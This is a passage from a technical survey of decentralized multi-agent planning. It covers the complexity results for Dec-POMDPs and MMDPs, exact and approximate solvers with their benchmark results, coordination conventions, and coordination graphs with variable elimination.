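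This safeguard gives each agent a small clue, one digit of its partner's square, before it answers. If that digit differs from its own, the agent knows the squares are different. But neighboring squares lie in the same row or column, so they share many digits. If the visible digits match, the agent must answer from their common table, because its partner might have the same square. This is enough to make the agents obey the rules for every pair of neighbors.

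The whole process takes 44 steps for n = 1,024. At each step, anyone who had both agents' observations would know the state exactly and would only have to solve an MDP, which is P-complete. Dividing the same information between two agents makes the problem NEXP-complete. Some Dec-MDPs are easier, but only under further assumptions about how independent the agents are.

### Settling for a nearly optimal policy

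The tiling proof alone does not rule out an efficient way to find nearly optimal policies. If a puzzle has no solution, the agents might still memorize a tiling with a single flaw. With n = 1,024, the environment would draw the pair of squares that exposes the flaw about once in a trillion attempts. The expected reward would be about −10⁻¹², compared with 0 for a perfect tiling, so a planner with an error tolerance of 0.001 would not need to distinguish the two.

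In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003), Rabinovich and colleagues studied approximation by representing teams as multi-prover interactive protocols. In these protocols, a questioner tests the claims of several "provers" who cannot talk to one another, much as a detective questions suspects in separate rooms. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had shown in 1991 that a questioner with two provers can verify the answer to any problem in NEXP. Such a protocol can expose a false claim with high probability, so the best value the team can achieve is much higher when the claim is true than when it is false.

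Rabinovich and colleagues concluded that finding a joint policy within a guaranteed small error of the optimum is also NEXP-hard. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) report in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that this holds even for Dec-MDPs. An efficient method may still find excellent policies for many problems, but it cannot guarantee this for every problem.

### Teams that act forever

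If the horizon is infinite, the planning problem is undecidable even for a single agent, which means no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable under several ways of adding up rewards. Since a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, Bernstein and colleagues could extend the result to teams. It also covers two-agent Dec-MDPs, because adding a second agent that sees the state but has no influence to any POMDP produces a Dec-MDP.

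Approximation helps in some of these cases. Many infinite-horizon models discount the future, for instance by multiplying the reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. If every reward is between -1 and 1, everything after the first 100 steps changes the total by less than 0.0003. A planner can therefore ignore the later steps and solve a finite problem, though that problem may still be very hard. Without discounting, the planner may never reach a point where it can safely stop. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that even approximate versions of the problem are undecidable when the team maximizes its long-run average reward.

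### Proved and conditional intractability

The time hierarchy theorem shows that EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, is larger than P, the class solvable in polynomial time. NEXP contains all of EXP, so no NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. This conclusion does not depend on any unproved assumption.

For problems that are complete for NP or PSPACE, the corresponding conclusion is conditional:

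| Finite-horizon problem | Complete for | Is there a polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P | Yes |
| Dec-MDP whose agents interact only through the reward | NP | Only if P = NP |
| POMDP | PSPACE | Only if P = PSPACE |
| Dec-POMDP or general Dec-MDP, two or more agents | NEXP | No |

Most complexity theorists expect the answer to be no in the two conditional rows as well, but nobody has proved it. If P = NP, there would be a polynomial-time algorithm for the Dec-MDPs in the second row. EXP would also equal NEXP, so there would be an exponential-time algorithm for general Dec-POMDPs, but still not a polynomial-time one.

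The time needed to solve the hardest Dec-POMDPs is less certain. Trying every joint policy takes doubly exponential time. If EXP and NEXP differ, as most theorists believe, the worst cases need more than exponential time, but that would not prove they need doubly exponential time.

Dec-POMDPs are probably not just POMDPs in another form. Garrido-Merchán observes that an efficient translation into a POMDP of polynomial size would make PSPACE, EXP and NEXP the same class, which almost nobody expects. Exact translations into single-agent problems do exist, but the new problems are exponentially larger. A planner can use single-agent methods on them, but the underlying difficulty remains.

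### Worst cases and typical cases

NEXP-completeness is a worst-case result, so we can't tell from it how common the hardest cases are, or whether a particular team of robots faces one. Even the tiling translation produces some easy problems. If the only rule is that neighboring tiles must have different colors, a chessboard pattern works. Each agent can add its row and column numbers and name one color if the sum is even and the other if it is odd, so no one has to search for or store a table of a million answers.

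A problem's complexity class can be a poor guide to how hard it is in practice. In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein studied Dec-MDPs in which agents affect each other only through particular events, for example when one agent must finish a task before another can start the next. Earlier experiments had suggested that such problems might be easier on average. Allen and Zilberstein proved that they are still NEXP-complete in the worst case, though the complexity falls if there are very few of these dependencies.

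Common benchmarks may also be easier than the general theory suggests. Tessera and colleagues trained agents with memory and agents that reacted only to their current observation in 37 scenarios used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, including versions of the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. Both kinds of agent used the same algorithms and matched random seeds. Memory gave a reliable advantage in only 43% of the scenarios. In the others, agents without memory did about as well, even though a Dec-POMDP policy may in general need the whole local history.

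This result depends on the training methods as well as the tasks. In some scenarios, there may be a better policy that relies on memory but that neither type of training found. The need for memory also varied widely between benchmarks. MPE, a set of simple movement and signaling tasks, was the only benchmark where every scenario required both memory and coordination. In one of these tasks, a stationary speaker sees the goal, and a mobile listener must learn it through a narrow message channel.

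## How far do general planning methods reach?

Researchers test how many steps a planner can handle in practice on a shared set of small benchmarks, nearly all with two agents. Most planners that accept any Dec-POMDP build on one of four ideas. Dynamic programming builds policy trees from the last step backward, while heuristic search builds them from the first step forward. A third approach converts the team's problem into a single-agent one, and a fourth improves one agent's policy at a time.

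### Building trees from the last step

Dynamic programming starts with the last step and works backwards, as it does for an MDP. The planner does not yet know what the agents will believe when they reach that step, so it keeps every policy tree that might turn out to be useful. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (2013), summarize the method, which Eric Hansen, Daniel Bernstein and Shlomo Zilberstein introduced in 2004:

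1. For each agent, list the one-step trees, one for each action.
2. Discard a tree if some other tree, or a random mixture of others, does at least as well in every state and against every tree the teammates might follow.
3. Build all trees that are one step longer by choosing a first action and, for each observation, one of the surviving trees.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the trees cover the whole horizon, then pick the combination with the highest value at the initial distribution.

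In Dec-Tiger, the planner can't discard any of the three one-step trees. Opening the left door, for example, is the best choice if the tiger is on the right and the partner listens. The planner therefore builds all 27 two-step trees. Eighteen of them begin by opening a door, which makes the next sound random. The planner can discard the 12 of these that react to the sound, because each is worth exactly the average of two trees that ignore it, so one of those two is always at least as good. With at most 15 trees left for each agent, the planner builds no more than 3 × 15² = 675 three-step trees instead of 2,187.

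This pruning always keeps an optimal policy, but it also keeps many trees for situations that will not arise. In 2006 Szer and Charpillet built trees only for beliefs the agents could reach. Seuken and Zilberstein went further and kept a fixed number of trees, k, at every step, so each agent has at most |Aᵢ| × k^|Ωᵢ| new trees per step, however long the horizon. With k = 10 this is 300 trees in Dec-Tiger but 400,000 in Cooperative Box Pushing, where each robot has five possible observations. A later version therefore considers only the most likely observations. These shortcuts give up the guarantee of an optimal policy.

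### Searching from the first step

*MAA∗* (Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein, 2005, reposted 2012) works in the opposite direction. Its algorithm, multi-agent A∗, searches through partial joint policies, which fix the agents' actions up to some step and leave the rest open. It scores each one by adding the exact expected reward for the fixed steps to an optimistic estimate for the remaining steps, and always extends the one with the highest score. Since the estimate is never too low, the algorithm can ignore any partial policy that scores less than a complete policy it has already found.

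The estimate comes from an easier model. The planner can pretend that the agents will see the full state from then on, as in an MMDP, or that they will share all their observations, as in an MPOMDP. For two steps of Dec-Tiger, the scores after the first joint action are:

| First joint action | Expected reward | Score if agents then see the state | Score if agents then share observations |
|---|---|---|---|
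| Both listen | −2 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Both open the same door | −15 | 5 | −17 |
| One opens a door, one listens | −46 | −26 | −48 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −80 | −102 |

The planner first extends the policy in which both agents listen, and finds that its best completion is worth −4. With the full-state estimate, it must also check the two joint actions in which both agents open the same door, because their estimated value of 5 is higher than −4. It can rule out the other six joint actions, so it examines 243 of the 729 joint policies. With the shared-observation estimate, it examines only 81, but this better estimate takes longer to compute because the number of possible joint beliefs can grow exponentially with the horizon.

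The original algorithm extends a partial policy one whole step at a time, choosing an action for every observation history of every agent. At the sixth step of Dec-Tiger, each of the two agents has 32 possible observation histories and three actions to choose from, so a partial policy has 3⁶⁴ extensions, or about 3 × 10³⁰. The algorithm in Koops's master's thesis, *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs* (2024), fixes one action for one history of one agent at a time. Each partial policy then has only three extensions, but a complete six-step policy takes 126 decisions.

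Koops combines this with Oliehoek and colleagues' technique for merging histories. Two histories can share an action without loss if they lead to the same beliefs about the state and the teammates' histories. For example, if both Dec-Tiger agents have listened five times, each needs to remember only how many sounds came from the left, which reduces 32 histories to six groups. Koops also uses a tighter estimate, in which the agents share only a few early observations and then act separately again.

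### The longest horizons with proved optima

The table gives the longest horizons for which Koops reports a proven optimal value from this exact search. Each run had half an hour and 16 GB of memory on a desktop processor, and the times are for the fastest of five settings.

| Benchmark | States | Actions and observations per agent | Steps | Optimal value | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 2 | 3 and 2 | 12 | 20.76 | 659 |
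| Fire Fighting (four houses) | 2,025 | 4 and 2 | 5 | −16.84 | 602 |
| Grid (meeting on a 2 × 2 grid) | 16 | 5 and 2 | 6 | 3.72 | 83 |
| Grid3x3 (meeting on a 3 × 3 grid) | 81 | 5 and 9 | 6 | 1.49 | 10 |
| Cooperative Box Pushing | 100 | 4 and 5 | 5 | 107.73 | 6 |
| Mars Rovers | 256 | 6 and 8 | 9 | 24.32 | 122 |
| Hotel | 16 | 3 and 4 | 2,000 | 10,002.19 | 56 |
| Recycling Robots | 4 | 3 and 2 | 1,500 | 4,616.48 | 112 |
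| Broadcast Channel | 4 | 2 and 2 | 1,500 | 1,357.66 | 1,649 |

A related program by Koops, designed to compute upper bounds, went one step further on Fire Fighting and both grid problems. On the same machine, the earlier clustering method of Oliehoek and colleagues reached six steps of Dec-Tiger, four each of Box Pushing and Mars Rovers, and 80 of Recycling Robots.

The horizons fall into two ranges, 12 steps or fewer and 1,500 or more. In Hotel and Recycling Robots, the agents do not affect each other's states or observations, and each knows its own part of the state. Their histories collapse into at most four groups per step in Hotel and two in Recycling Robots. In Broadcast Channel, the optimal policy never has both computers send at once, so no collisions occur and the observations carry no useful information. Grid3x3 has the same independence properties as Hotel, but each agent has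 nine possible observations and the search space remains large.

The proofs also show that the Dec-Tiger totals that approximate methods had found for six, seven and ten steps are optimal. Every optimum from six steps to twelve equals the total from a series of shorter games. For example, the eight-step optimum of 12.22 is the total from one three-step game and one five-step game, whose optimal total is 7.03, and the twelve-step optimum is the total from four three-step games.

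### Turning the team into one planner

A central planner knows the model and the policies it has chosen, so it can compute the probability of each combination of a hidden state and the agents' local histories without seeing what the agents observe. Dibangoye and colleagues call this distribution the occupancy state. After both Dec-Tiger agents have listened once, for example, the occupancy state has eight entries. The probability that the tiger is on the left and both agents heard it there is 0.5 × 0.7225, or about 0.361.

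At each step, the planner chooses a joint decision rule, which assigns an action to every local history of every agent. The occupancy state and the rule together determine the next occupancy state exactly, because the distribution already covers every random outcome. The planner can therefore work backwards:

Vₜ(η) = max_δ [ R(η, δ) + Vₜ₊₁(η′) ]

Here η is the occupancy state, δ is the joint decision rule, R(η, δ) is the expected reward at this step, and η′ is the next occupancy state.

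Dibangoye and colleagues proved that this recursion gives an optimal joint policy and that V is the maximum of a collection of linear functions, as it is in a POMDP. A calculation at one occupancy state therefore gives a lower bound on V at all the others, and planners can adapt POMDP algorithms to teams.

The new problem is hard to solve because of its size. At the tenth step of Dec-Tiger, each agent has 512 possible observation histories, so the occupancy state can have 2 × 512² = 524,288 entries, and the team has 3¹⁰²⁴ joint decision rules to choose from. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) applies the same idea to games between opponents and still treats the size of the decision space as the main obstacle.

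Dibangoye and colleagues' algorithm, FB-HSVI, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value. It repeatedly follows the most promising decision rules from the first step to the last, tightening the upper bound on the way forward and the lower bound on the way back. If the two bounds come within a chosen error of each other, the policy is provably within that error of optimal. The algorithm also merges equivalent histories and, where possible, uses only recent observations.

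Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, choose the decision rule for one agent at a time, although the agents still act simultaneously. This does not reduce the value of the best plan, because the planner can choose the first agent's rule while accounting for the second agent's best choice. With a linear estimate of future value, the planner can also choose the current agent's action separately for each history. The computation needed to choose a rule then grows only polynomially with the size of the occupancy state, but that size still grows exponentially with the horizon.

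With a one-hour limit on a single processor core, the program handled 100 steps with two agents and ten steps with up to seven agents. On a three-agent version of Dec-Tiger, it found a ten-step policy with a value of 11.29, while a version of the program that chose all the agents' rules together ran out of time. These figures are the best of three runs and have not been proved optimal.

### Improving one agent at a time

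In 2003, Nair and colleagues proposed joint equilibrium-based search for policies (JESP), which requires less computation. The planner starts with any joint policy and replaces one agent's policy with a best response to the others. It repeats this for each agent in turn until no agent can improve the team's value by changing its policy alone. The team's value never falls, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must stop.

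JESP stops at a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no single agent can improve, but this may be far from the best joint policy. Suppose the Dec-Tiger agents have one step to act and JESP starts with a policy in which both open the right-hand door, for an expected reward of −15. If one agent switches to listening, the expected reward falls to −46, and if it switches to the left-hand door, the reward falls to −100. JESP therefore stops at once, even though the agents would get −2 if both listened.

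To keep the best-response POMDPs smaller, later versions represent each policy as a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states and moves between them as observations arrive. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to problems in which only the initial state is uncertain. Each best response is then a deterministic POMDP, for which faster solvers exist. The paper introduces benchmarks that scale to millions of states and thousands of observations per agent, but its planner still guarantees only an equilibrium.

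In April 2026, Sinha and colleagues published a risk-seeking method intended to avoid poor equilibria. They illustrate it with a one-step game in which two agents earn 2 if both choose action a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 if they differ. If agent 2 chooses a with probability 0.9, agent 1 expects 0.8 from a and −8.4 from b. Ordinary best responses therefore lead both agents to a, for a reward of 2 instead of 6.

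The new method replaces the expected reward with (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], where X is the total reward and λ is a positive number. This gives extra weight to high rewards. With λ = 1, action a scores about 1.9 and action b about 3.7, so agent 1 chooses b and agent 2 follows. The planner gradually reduces λ to zero, so it ends up maximizing the ordinary expected reward. It also mixes each new policy with the old one to avoid abandoning alternatives too early.

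Sinha and colleagues restrict each agent to a few memory states, so each round of updates takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the agents' memory. They prove that, for a fixed λ, the method converges to a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its rule at a single step. This is weaker than a JESP equilibrium, because an agent might still gain by both storing an observation at one step and using it at the next, even though neither change helps alone.

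With two memory states per agent, the method found policies that match the proven optima for six and nine steps of Dec-Tiger. For eight steps, its policy was worth only 8.38, compared with the optimum of 12.22. For ten steps, where the optimum is 15.18, the full method reached 13.76. Ordinary alternating best responses, without the method's two changes, reached −20, which is what the agents get by listening at every step.

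### The best policies found for longer horizons

Beyond the reach of exact search, a planner can still find a good policy and compare its value with an upper bound. Koops and Koops and colleagues look for policies that use only the last few observations, and discard the least promising partial policies along the way. They compute upper bounds from easier versions of the problem, for instance one in which the agents learn the true state every few steps. The values below are the highest that the planners in this section have found, and none of them is proved optimal:

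| Benchmark | Steps | Best value found | Found by | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Box Pushing | 100 | 2,433.51 | Koops | 2,437.45 |
| Grid3x3 | 50 | 44.35 | Koops | 44.38 |
| Mars Rovers | 100 | 255.18 | Peralez and colleagues | 264.85 |
| Grid | 20 | 14.81 | Koops | 17.03 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.91 | Koops; Peralez and colleagues | 206.44 |

The Box Pushing policy is within 0.2% of the optimum, although exact search goes no further than five steps. Koops and colleagues found the policy in about 400 seconds, and a faster search found one with a value of 2,431 in nine seconds. For Dec-Tiger, the smallest of these problems, the optimum could be up to 21% higher than the best value found.

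Dec-Tiger is difficult despite its small size, partly because agents need memory to do well. Sinha and colleagues found that agents with no memory could earn 252.63 over 100 steps in Mars Rovers, close to the best known value. In Dec-Tiger, memoryless agents earned −123.01, while agents with four memory states earned 152.04. Sinha and colleagues argue that the field needs benchmarks that require more memory, as well as larger ones.

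Even in Dec-Tiger, the best published value can be well below the optimum. For 20 steps, the published policies are worth 28.75 (FB-HSVI), 29.12 (Koops), 30.37 (Peralez and colleagues) and 31.58 (Sinha and colleagues). But the agents could earn 32.98 by playing five optimal three-step games and one optimal five-step game. The gap is larger in the five-agent results of Peralez and colleagues, whose best four-step policy is worth 3.84 and best eight-step policy is worth −5.43. If the five-agent version resets as the original does, using the four-step policy twice would earn 7.68.

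## What changes when every agent sees the full state?

Dec-Tiger becomes easy if both agents can always see where the tiger is, even after a reset. At each step they open the treasure door together for a reward of 20. Over two steps they earn 40, compared with −4 when they can only listen. Over 100 steps they earn 2,000, while the best known policy for the ordinary version is worth 170.91.

When every agent sees the full state, the problem becomes a multiagent Markov decision process (MMDP). Boutilier introduced the model in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) to study how far single-agent planning and learning methods extend to teams.

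### One planner for the whole team

An MMDP is a Dec-POMDP with full observability, which means that each agent's own observation reveals the whole state. Formally, each agent i has a function φᵢ that turns its observations into states, such that

O(o | a, s′) > 0 implies φᵢ(oᵢ) = s′

for every joint action a, next state s′ and joint observation o. The agents must also know the initial state before they first act. Their observations need not be identical. One robot might use a camera and another a radio beacon, as long as each can always work out the state.

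Agents that know the state can ignore their histories, as in an ordinary MDP. The planner can therefore treat the team as a single agent whose actions are joint actions, and use the MDP's dynamic programming equation with the maximum taken over joint actions.

Oliehoek and Amato compare this imaginary single agent to a puppeteer who moves all the agents at once. The solution assigns a joint action, a list with one action per agent, to each state at each step. Agent i looks at the state and takes the i-th action, so the solution splits into one state-to-action rule per agent.

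Splitting control between the agents loses nothing when each of them sees the full state. In Dec-Tiger with a visible tiger, a central controller can assign the nine joint actions to the two states in 9² = 81 ways. Each separate agent has 3² = 9 rules for choosing among its three actions, so the two agents can produce the same 81 combinations. When the agents could only listen, they could not reproduce most of a central controller's responses.

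Full observability also means that an agent's knowledge of the state no longer depends on its partner's policy, so the planner can work backwards as usual. At each step, it compares only nine joint actions in each of two states. Agents also don't need to inform one another about the state. In the earlier parcel and blackboard example, agent 2 would see which box held the parcel, and the team would earn 10 instead of 9.5.

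This assumption is strong for a team that is spread out. If the state includes every robot's position, each robot must know all the others' positions throughout the task. *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions* (2025) describes a joint policy for an MMDP as essentially a policy for the product MDP, whose states combine the local states of all the agents.

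### When several joint actions are equally good

In Dec-Tiger with a visible tiger, each state has only one best joint action. Boutilier pointed out that agents can run into trouble when there are several. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each can keep to its own left or its own right. The team's reward is:

| | Robot 2 keeps left | Robot 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 keeps left** | 10 | 0 |
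| **Robot 1 keeps right** | 0 | 10 |

The two optimal joint actions are ⟨left, left⟩ and ⟨right, right⟩. Both robots see the full state and know the reward table, so both can calculate that the state has a value of 10. But if each picks an optimal joint action at random and plays its own part in it, they pick different ones half the time, and the expected reward is only 5.

This problem arises when the robots plan or learn separately. A central computer avoids it by choosing one joint policy and giving each robot its part. Garrido-Merchán therefore warns that treating a team as an MDP over joint actions is correct for a central planner but not for independent learners. The MDP gives the right optimal value, but when several joint actions are optimal, it does not determine which one each agent will take its part from.

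One remedy is for the robots to agree in advance on an order for the agents and for each agent's actions. Each robot then lists the optimal joint actions, keeps those in which robot 1's action comes earliest, and breaks any remaining ties by robot 2's action. If left comes before right, both robots select ⟨left, left⟩. This works only if they find the same set of optimal joint actions, so a rounding error that makes one robot miss a tie could still cause a collision.

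A designer can also impose a convention directly, such as "always keep right", so the robots don't have to list the optimal joint actions when they meet.

If the robots have no agreed rule, they can learn one. For example, they might choose sides at random until they pass each other, then repeat whatever worked. Two robots need two attempts on average. If ten robots all had to choose the same side, each attempt would have a 1 in 512 chance of success, so they would need 512 attempts on average.

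The time spent learning affects the value of earlier decisions. Suppose robot 1 can take a detour that avoids the meeting, for a team reward of 7. A planner that assumes perfect coordination values the corridor at 10 and always sends the robot into it. But if the robots have no convention yet and will meet only once, the corridor is worth 5 and the detour is better. With more meetings ahead, an early success is also useful later:

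| Possible meetings left, with no convention yet | Value of trying the corridor now | Value of taking the detour now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | ½ × 20 + ½ × 7 = 13.5 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| 3 | ½ × 30 + ½ × 14 = 22 | 7 + 14 = 21 |

To calculate these values, the planner needs to know whether the robots have already passed successfully, which is not part of the physical state. *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) proposed adding this kind of information to the state. The planner can then use an extended form of dynamic programming that accounts for the risk of failing to coordinate.

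### Learning the best joint action

Learning is harder when agents can settle on a joint action that works but is not the best. Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* distinguished learners that ignore their teammates from learners that estimate both their teammates' strategies and the values of joint actions.

*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na et al., 2026) uses a small game to show how common methods can fail. Two agents earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, and 20 if both choose C. If they choose differently, they lose 20. Each agent begins by choosing A with probability 0.6. If the remaining probability is split equally between B and C, an agent expects −5 from A, −14 from B and −12 from C. Each agent, taken separately, therefore does better by choosing A more often. Methods that update the agents independently and methods that update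 them in turn both settle on ⟨A, A⟩, which earns 5 instead of 20.

The new method treats the simultaneous choice as a sequence in which agent 1 goes first and agent 2 responds to agent 1's action probabilities. If agent 1 commits to C, agent 2's best response is also C, so C is worth 20 to agent 1, while A is worth 5. This sequence exists only in the calculation. The agents still act at the same time and don't have to communicate, because agent 2 sees the same state and can work out agent 1's action probabilities from its copy of agent 1's policy. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that this approach finds an optimal joint policy for an MMDP when the learner can store its values and policies in tables.

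Larger problems require neural networks, for which the guarantee does not hold. In simulated warehouses with up to 12 robots, the method still outperformed all the alternatives tested, with the widest gaps for eight and 12 robots. Its advantage was less clear in five scenarios from the video game StarCraft. It had the highest average score in three, an older method called QMIX did best in the other two, and the two methods' error ranges overlapped in all five. The method also requires more computation as teams grow. Each agent has to compute the action probabilities of every agent before it, so the number of these computations grows with the square of the team's size.

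### How large the tables become

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that MDPs are P-complete, and the same is true of MMDPs. A computer can therefore solve an MMDP in time polynomial in the size of its tables, though probably not with a highly parallel algorithm. However, the tables grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Suppose each robot has five actions and can stand on any of 25 squares:

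| Robots | Joint actions | States | Entries in the reward table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 2 | 25 | 625 | 15,625 |
| 4 | 625 | 390,625 | 244,140,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | about 9.3 × 10²⁰ |

With ten robots, even a single state has nearly ten million joint actions to compare, and an eleventh robot would multiply that number by five. Learning algorithms face the same growth, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that some become impractical for large teams because their policies depend on the joint action.

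The problem remains even when a planner looks at only part of the future. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, simulates possible futures and stores them in a tree, but each state in the tree can have a separate branch for every joint action. With ten robots, there are about 10¹⁴ sequences of two joint actions. *MALinZero* (2025) identifies this growth as a major difficulty in applying tree search to teams.

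The problem often has a much shorter description. If the robots move independently on the same map, the planner can store just one robot's movement probabilities and the number of robots. *Multiagent Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Jonáš, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) studies problems of this kind, in which several vehicles set out for a target and the team wants the first one to arrive as early as possible. One example is sending several cars with blood to the same hospital.

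The cars do not affect each other's movements, but they still have to choose their routes together. Suppose route a always takes two steps, while route b takes either one or four steps with equal probability. A single car should choose a, because b takes 2.5 steps on average. If two cars both choose a, the first arrives after two steps. If one car takes each route, the expected time of the first arrival falls to ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 steps.

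When every vehicle's position is known, a planner can coordinate the vehicles by solving the product MDP, which takes time polynomial in the size of the map but exponential in the number of vehicles. Jonáš and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE. In their tests with four vehicles, the exact method solved no map of 20 or more squares within five minutes. Even a 20-square map has 20⁴ = 160,000 joint states, with up to 256 joint actions in each.

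Full observability still helps if the number of vehicles is fixed, because the exact method takes polynomial time. If each vehicle knows only its own position, the problem is NP-hard even with two vehicles. However, an approximate method handled 20 such vehicles on maps of 250 squares in under 85 seconds. On the small maps that both methods could solve, its expected arrival times differed from the coordinated optimum by only 0.01 steps on average. Knowing the other vehicles' positions therefore helped little on those maps, though Jonáš and colleagues prove that it can be arbitrarily valuable in other problems.

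Some compactly described MDPs are harder still. If the description lists state variables and how they influence one another, and the plan may be exponentially long, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXP-complete. So no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every such problem, even with a single decision-maker that sees the full state.

### Eliminating agents one at a time

A factored MMDP represents the state as a list of variables, each of which depends directly on only a few variables and actions from the previous step. The reward is a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables and agents. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) showed how a team can use this structure to choose a joint action without checking every one.

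They draw a coordination graph with one node for each agent and a line between any two agents whose actions appear in the same local term. For example, suppose three cameras stand in a row and each can turn left (L) or right (R). In the present state, the team's total value is Q₁₂(a₁, a₂) + Q₂₃(a₂, a₃), so the graph is a chain with camera 2 in the middle. The two terms are:

| Actions of the pair | Q₁₂ (cameras 1 and 2) | Q₂₃ (cameras 2 and 3) |
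|---|---|---|
| L, L | 4 | 0 |
| L, R | 0 | 2 |
| R, L | 1 | 5 |
| R, R | 3 | 1 |

The planner can find the best joint action by eliminating one camera at a time:

1. Camera 3 affects only Q₂₃. If camera 2 turns left, camera 3's best response is right, for a value of 2. If camera 2 turns right, its best response is left, for a value of 5. The planner records these two values and responses and sets camera 3 aside.
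2. Camera 2's choice now depends only on camera 1. If camera 1 turns left, camera 2 can turn left for 4 + 2 = 6 or right for 0 + 5 = 5, so it should turn left. If camera 1 turns right, the totals are 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 5 = 8, so camera 2 should turn right.
3. Camera 1 compares 6 with 8 and turns right. Working back through the recorded responses, camera 2 turns right and camera 3 turns left.

The best joint action is ⟨R, R, L⟩, with a value of 8. ⟨L, L⟩ would be best for cameras 1 and 2 if Q₁₂ were the only term, but the value that camera 3 can add makes ⟨R, R⟩ better.

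With three cameras, the planner could just as easily check all eight joint actions. The savings are much larger for longer chains. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, but a chain of ten needs only nine tables of 25 entries, or 225 numbers. Elimination goes through each table once, so each additional agent adds 25 entries instead of multiplying the work by five.

### The width of the graph

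Elimination takes more computation when the graph has loops. Guestrin and colleagues give an example with four agents in a ring, where agent 4 shares one term with agent 2 and another with agent 3. Agent 4's best action depends on what both neighbors do, so eliminating it creates a new table over the actions of agents 2 and 3, who previously shared no term. If each agent has five actions, filling in this table means checking 125 combinations, compared with 25 for each step along a chain.

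The amount of computation grows exponentially with the graph's induced width. This is the largest number of remaining agents that an eliminated agent's choice depends on. The width is one for a chain and two for a ring. For 100 agents in a 10 × 10 grid, it is ten even with the best elimination order, so the tables can again have 5¹⁰ entries. If every agent shares a term with every other, the first elimination involves all the joint actions.

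The order in which the planner eliminates agents also matters. In a star, where nine outer agents each share a term with a central one, the planner should eliminate the outer agents first, because each depends only on the center. If it starts with the center, it has to consider all 9,765,625 joint actions.

As *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) notes, finding the exact best joint action is NP-hard for general graphs with cycles, even if each term involves only two agents. Approximate methods avoid building the large tables. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Max-Sum, which repeatedly passes messages around the graph about the value of each agent's possible actions. Cycles can keep these messages from settling, so the method applies damping, which makes them change more gradually. Max-Sum finds the best joint action on graphs without cycles but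 may miss it on graphs that have them.

Some tasks also do not break down into pairs. *Action-Graph Policies* proves that sums of pairwise terms cannot represent every team's values. Suppose three robots earn 10 if they all lift a heavy can together and 0 otherwise. In any sum of pairwise terms, the four joint actions with an odd number of lifters must have the same total value as the four with an even number. In this task the totals are 10 and 0, so the planner needs a term that covers all three robots.

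### A compact reward does not guarantee a compact value function

A coordination graph is useful only if the quantity to be maximized is a sum of small terms. The immediate reward in a factored MMDP has this form, but the planner also has to consider future rewards. In a row of computers where faults spread between neighbors, a computer's condition at the next step depends on its neighbors. Its condition two steps ahead also depends on their neighbors, and so on. The optimal value function can therefore depend on the whole row in a way that does not split into small terms.

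Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) proved that this difficulty can be unavoidable, under a widely believed but unproved assumption in complexity theory. They constructed factored MDPs with simple, linear rewards whose optimal policies and value functions have no compact representation in any standard form. The same is true even of policies that are much worse than optimal.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) shows a similar gap for circuits with a fixed number of layers. In a broad class of MDPs, small circuits of this kind can compute the transitions and rewards, but computing the optimal value of each action requires exponentially large ones. Circuits with more layers might represent those values compactly.

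Guestrin and colleagues deal with the problem by approximating the value function as a weighted sum of small functions chosen in advance. The planner finds the weights by solving a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints. The full program has one constraint for every combination of state and joint action, but the planner can compress the constraints with the same elimination method. There is no general guarantee that the resulting policy is close to optimal, because the chosen functions may be too simple to represent the true values.

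They tested the method on networks of computers, each with an agent that decides when to reboot it. A dead computer makes its neighbors more likely to fail, a reboot destroys any running process, and the team earns a reward of 1 for each process that finishes. A network of 30 computers has more than 10²⁸ states and about a billion joint actions, which gives more than 10³⁷ constraints before compression. For a given type of network and set of functions, the running time grew only linearly with the number of agents.

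The policies earned more reward than those from two earlier methods based on sharing rewards or values between agents, and came close to an upper bound on the optimum. They also made practical sense. In a star-shaped network, for example, the agent for the central server rebooted it as soon as it became faulty, even if this destroyed a process. The agents for the outer computers waited to reboot them until the process finished or the computer died. But the graph's width still limited the method. In a network of connected rings, the width was too large for the planner to use functions that covered pairs of neighbors.

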